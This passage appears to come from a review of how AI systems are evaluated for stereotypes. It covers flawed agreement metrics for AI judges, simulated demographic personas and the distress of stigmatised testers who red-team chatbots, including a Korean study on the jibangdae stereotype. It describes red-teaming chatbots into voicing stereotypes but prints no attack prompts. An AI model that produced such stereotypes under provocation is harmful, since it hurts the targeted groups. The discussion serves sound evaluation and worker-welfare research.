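The human ratings aren't a neutral standard either. All the raters lived in one country, and 89.9 per cent were White. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a fairly uniform panel because they expected a global one to produce more conflicting ratings. They acknowledge that British raters may miss stereotypes that people elsewhere would find harmful.

### A comparison that flatters the AI

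Evaluators often test an AI judge by combining several people's ratings into one number, usually the median, and checking how closely the AI matches it. They then compare this with how closely the people match one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) showed that when people disagree, this comparison can make an AI judge look better than it is.

Suppose three people rate a text 1, 3 and 5, and the AI rates it 3. The median is 3, so the AI's error is zero, while the people differ from one another by an average of 2.7 points. This makes the AI look like a better judge than the people, even though it may only have picked the middle of the scale.

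A fairer method compares each person with the median of the other two. The person who gave a 1 is 3 points away from the others' median of 4, the person who gave a 3 matches the others' median exactly, and the person who gave a 5 is 3 points away. The average human error falls to 2. The AI still looks better, partly because the example was chosen because people disagreed on it. When an evaluator picks the items on which people disagree most, those people are bound to agree poorly, while the AI's scores play no part in the selection.

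To test for this, He and colleagues put a person in the AI's place. When judging whether disputed summaries of computer code covered the right content, the person showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo had. Under the fairer comparison, the best AI judges from the original studies did worse overall than people across three sets of programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better either.

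The problem with the comparison is general, even though newer models than these exist and rating code is different from rating insults. In ImpactBench, for example, the AI judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. To know whether that is good, we would also need to know how often a single expert agrees with the majority of the others.

### Simulated members of a group

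Some researchers tell a model to answer as a member of a particular group. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, started from the DICES data and had three older models rate prompts with a demographic profile attached, such as a young Asian woman with a college education. The ratings hardly changed with the profile, which the paper presents as evidence that the method is "demographically robust". It could equally be evidence that the method fails, because DICES exists to capture differences between real people's ratings, and the models were supposed to reproduce those differences.

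Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared simulated answers with real ones from 3,200 people. For each of 16 identities, they collected answers from members of the group, from outsiders imitating a member, and from four models imitating a member. They measured whether the models' answers were more like the members' or the outsiders'.

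When asked what life is like for someone with impaired vision, the models gave responses significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The figure was 16 of 24 for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for White people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A blind person has little reason to bring this up, though a sighted person might imagine that blindness matters to the question in this way.

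The likely cause is that the text models learn from seldom records who wrote it. A passage containing the words "blind person" may well have been written by someone who can see. Training also rewards models for the most probable answer, so simulated members of a group tend to sound alike. This repeats the problem of one person speaking for the whole group.

The models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models would do. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to last as long as developers train models in the same way, but they don't extend that claim to other kinds of training. They found no such misrepresentation when the models did rating tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic. That finding offers limited reassurance, because changing the identity made little difference to the answers on those tasks.

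Wang and colleagues still think simulation can be acceptable for trying out a study before recruiting people, or when the material would distress real participants.

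## The cost to testers from stigmatised groups

Members of a targeted group can often recognise stereotypes that outsiders and AI models miss, but to do so they have to read insults about themselves. Red-teamers also have to provoke the insults. Including group members makes an evaluation stronger but may hurt the people it should protect.

### Provoking stereotypes about oneself

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied this dilemma in South Korea, where *jibangdae* is a derogatory term for universities outside the Seoul area. Employers may rate graduates of these universities below elite-university graduates who do identical work, and the prejudice extends to dating and marriage. Twenty students and graduates of these universities each spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini express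 the stereotype. They judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

Participants answered the same questionnaires before and after the task.

| Measure | What participants rated | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distress | How upset they felt at that moment, from 0 to 100 | Up 1.08 |
| Negative affect | How strongly they felt various unpleasant emotions | Up 1.00 |
| Stigma consciousness | How far they thought others judged them by their university | Up 0.71 |
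| Collective self-esteem | The worth of their group and their place in it | Down 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | Their own worth as a person | No significant change |
| Positive affect | How strongly they felt various pleasant emotions | No significant change |

The effect size here is

*d* = average change / standard deviation of the changes.

If the changes follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.08 means about 86 per cent of people became more distressed, and an effect of 0.47 means about 68 per cent thought less of their group.

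The effect size shows how consistent the rise in distress was, but not how severe. An average rise of 5.4 points with a standard deviation of 5 gives an effect size of 1.08, and so does an average rise of 27 points with a standard deviation of 25. The effect size also isn't comparable with those for stereotype threat on exam scores, because those studies divide by the spread of the scores rather than the spread of the changes.

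The fall in collective self-esteem is the least certain of the four changes. It was only just significant (*p* = .049), and Kim and colleagues compared ten before-and-after scores, counting the parts of the self-esteem questionnaire separately. The decline was clearest in how participants thought other people saw their group and in how worthy they felt as members of it. Their own regard for the group didn't change significantly. A rise in stigma consciousness is also hard to interpret, because people who come to expect more prejudice may be judging their situation accurately.

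The paper describes individual self-esteem as stable, which is too strong. Its figures imply a fall with an effect size of about 0.27, but a study of 20 people has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change only if the effect size is about 0.66 or larger. Participants' self-esteem may have stayed the same, or it may have fallen by an amount that the study was too small to detect.

### Hurt, pride and a wish for more time

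Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults without contesting them. Others felt ashamed or feared for their future. Several thought the chatbot was revealing what people privately believe, and one said, "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me."

Testers could also be hurt when they failed to get the chatbot to express the stereotype. One participant who never succeeded felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make it agree that *jibangdae* students were inferior. Other participants found its refusals comforting.

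Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, and most said they would take part again. They described pride in their skill, a better understanding of how easily people can manipulate chatbots, and a sense of protecting others like them. Kim and colleagues interpret this as empowerment. They may be right, but although they measured distress before and after the task, they didn't do the same for agency. The team that interviewed participants had also just taught them why red-teaming was valuable, which probably encouraged positive answers. Participants could also have wanted more time even if the task harmed them.

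### What the Korean study cannot show

Without a control group, we cannot tell how much of the distress came from the stereotype being about the participants themselves. Some of it might have come from reading abuse of any kind, or from 45 minutes of difficult work, which participants rated 8.4 out of 10 for effort. A better study would also ask regional graduates to provoke a stereotype about another group, and graduates of Seoul universities to provoke the *jibangdae* stereotype.

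The selection of participants could have biased the results in either direction. The researchers turned away seven applicants who reported possible signs of trauma, such as disturbed sleep or being constantly on guard, so the study may understate the harm to an unscreened group. But they also looked for people with bad experiences of the stereotype, who may have found the task more upsetting than other regional graduates would.

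Participants completed the second questionnaire straight after the task, before a meditation break and a debriefing, so it couldn't measure whether distress faded by the evening or returned a week later. No participant reported lasting distress, but the researchers didn't follow them up systematically. Professional testers may do such work for months, and a single session provides little evidence about the effects of doing so.

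### Evidence from people who do this for a living

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there was little empirical work on how red-teaming affects professional red-teamers psychologically. Much of the first-hand evidence comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 people in content moderation, data labelling and red-teaming in 2023 and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming. Some workers described guilt and intrusive thoughts, and the researchers found that being better at the job could make red-teamers feel worse about themselves. On average, though, the people surveyed rated their sleep between fair and good and said that nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare.

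Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming carries risks beyond those of viewing harmful material, because testers act out the harm. A tester may have to write like a white supremacist to find out whether a chatbot will join in. They compare this with acting, where performers who played patients with depression have developed similar symptoms in daily life. They also cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people showed signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. The stress was weaker when they communicated with the character only by text, as most people do with chatbots.

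These comparisons make harm plausible but don't show how common it is. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that testers in an early Anthropic red-teaming study felt positive about their tasks. For someone from a targeted group, the comparison with acting may understate the problem, since an actor can stop playing the character after work.

Content moderators are the best-studied comparison. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports questionnaire results suggesting that about 26 per cent of moderators had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), both in an international sample of 166 people and among 19 Americans. But when trained interviewers assessed the Americans, they found PTSD in only one of the 19. Three had a current mood disorder, compared with none of 26 data labellers and technology support workers. Nobody had assessed the moderators before they took the job, so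 the study can't show that moderation caused their problems. The gap between questionnaires and interviews is a reason not to treat the Korean participants' scores as evidence of illness.

### Who gets the worst material

Having testers check for stereotypes about their own group can put much more of the burden on a minority. Suppose a team of 20 includes two Muslims and has to test 300 conversations for anti-Muslim stereotypes. Each person handles 15 conversations if the whole team shares the work, but the two Muslims handle 150 each if it is assigned only to them.

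A red-teamer whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed didn't want a team "full of white guys" but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself could have lasting effects. *Organization Matters* (2025) quotes a tester who said that managers had replaced men with women on tests of AI pornography, until women did all of that work. The women have to read the results, though managers may see the assignment as a use of their expertise.

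Low pay makes this work harder to refuse. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025. The most common pay range was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. Eighty-nine respondents had seen graphic content at work and 60 saw it daily, but those who saw more of it did not earn more. The respondents belonged to a messaging channel run by a workers' collective, so they may not be typical.

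*Data Work in Egypt* (2026) found that three in four data workers on online platforms depended on them to pay their bills, and that 83 per cent worked mainly out of financial necessity. These figures cover data work in general, not specifically people testing stereotypes about themselves. But they show that a signed consent form may mean little when workers need the income they would lose by refusing a task.

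### Safeguards and what they lose

Screening protects the people a task would probably hurt most, but it may also exclude those who know the stereotype best. If testing is a job, the people excluded also lose income. People also do not always know their own limits. *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) describes a crowdworker who said they learned only from a violent task that they never wanted to see anyone injured again.

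Testers need a specific warning to give meaningful consent. The 11 crowdworkers in that study generally wanted to know what a task contained, while several of the 15 people who designed tasks feared that a detailed warning would put workers off. If it does, the evaluator loses testers, and those who remain may be unusually hardened to abuse and therefore judge it less harmful. Even so, a detailed warning is better than recruiting people by hiding what they will see. Filters that let workers hide sensitive tasks have a similar drawback, and they also leave the workers who use them with less work available.

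Breaks and short sessions limit how much one person sees at a time, but they also cut testers off just as they are improving. The Korean participants became much more effective after their first success. Using more testers for shorter periods makes up for this but exposes more people. The benefit of time limits isn't clear. Gauthier and colleagues found that hours spent on distressing material predicted symptoms only weakly, but most of the moderators they studied already spent about four hours a day or less on it. Moderators who thought poorly of their workplace culture were more depressed, so a time limit may help little when managers treat people badly.

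All the workers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. Pendse and colleagues report that moderators worried about upsetting the counsellor, or about the counsellor telling their employer. They also cite a study in which talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress but using mental health services was not. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek counselling, so this doesn't show that counselling fails. Support from other testers is a useful addition, though it passes some of the distress on to them, and confidentiality agreements may limit what contractors feel able to say.

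Better pay is a way to recognise both testers' expertise and the strain of the work. One crowdworker told Qian and colleagues that such tasks paid about $12.50 an hour, and several thought $30 to $50 would be fair. Some task designers objected that high pay would tempt people to ignore the warnings. This concern is reasonable, but low pay is a poor solution because people who need the money will do the work anyway, for less. A platform representative suggested letting workers choose between a harmful question and a larger number of harmless ones for the same total pay. Workers could then refuse harmful questions without losing income, though this costs the evaluator more and works only if there are enough harmless tasks. Some companies have begun to revise annotators' pay and offer mental health resources, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026).

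A right to stop means little if testers lose a day's wages by using it. The Korean participants kept their full $38 if they left early, and one asked to finish ten minutes before the end. But a crowdworker in the American and European study said they had "no option" but to complete a task that was distressing them. Early stops leave the evaluator with incomplete data, and the gaps aren't random, because testers probably stop when the system is at its worst. Discarding unfinished sessions would therefore make the system look safer than it is. The evaluator should keep them, with the tester's permission, and record why the person stopped.

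Partial automation can spare testers some of the writing. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that ready-made prompts were reassuring because someone else had thought of them. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) suggests that working through an invented character could give testers some emotional distance, but testers who keep their distance may draw less on the experience they were recruited for. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement, for the sake of both the results and the testers. Automation can also make the remaining work worse. *Locating Risk* (2025) observes that as machines take over routine labelling, people get more of the sensitive material. Evaluators could reduce this problem by using software to remove near-identical outputs, so that nobody has to read the same insult repeatedly.

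Kim and colleagues protected participants with screening, detailed consent, a short session, monitoring by researchers trained in counselling psychology, a break, a debriefing and guaranteed pay. Distress still rose, and because every participant had the same protections, the study can't show which helped. Randomised trials could compare them. In the meantime, the strongest case is for guaranteeing pay to anyone who stops, because it doesn't require predicting who will be hurt and costs little if few people stop.
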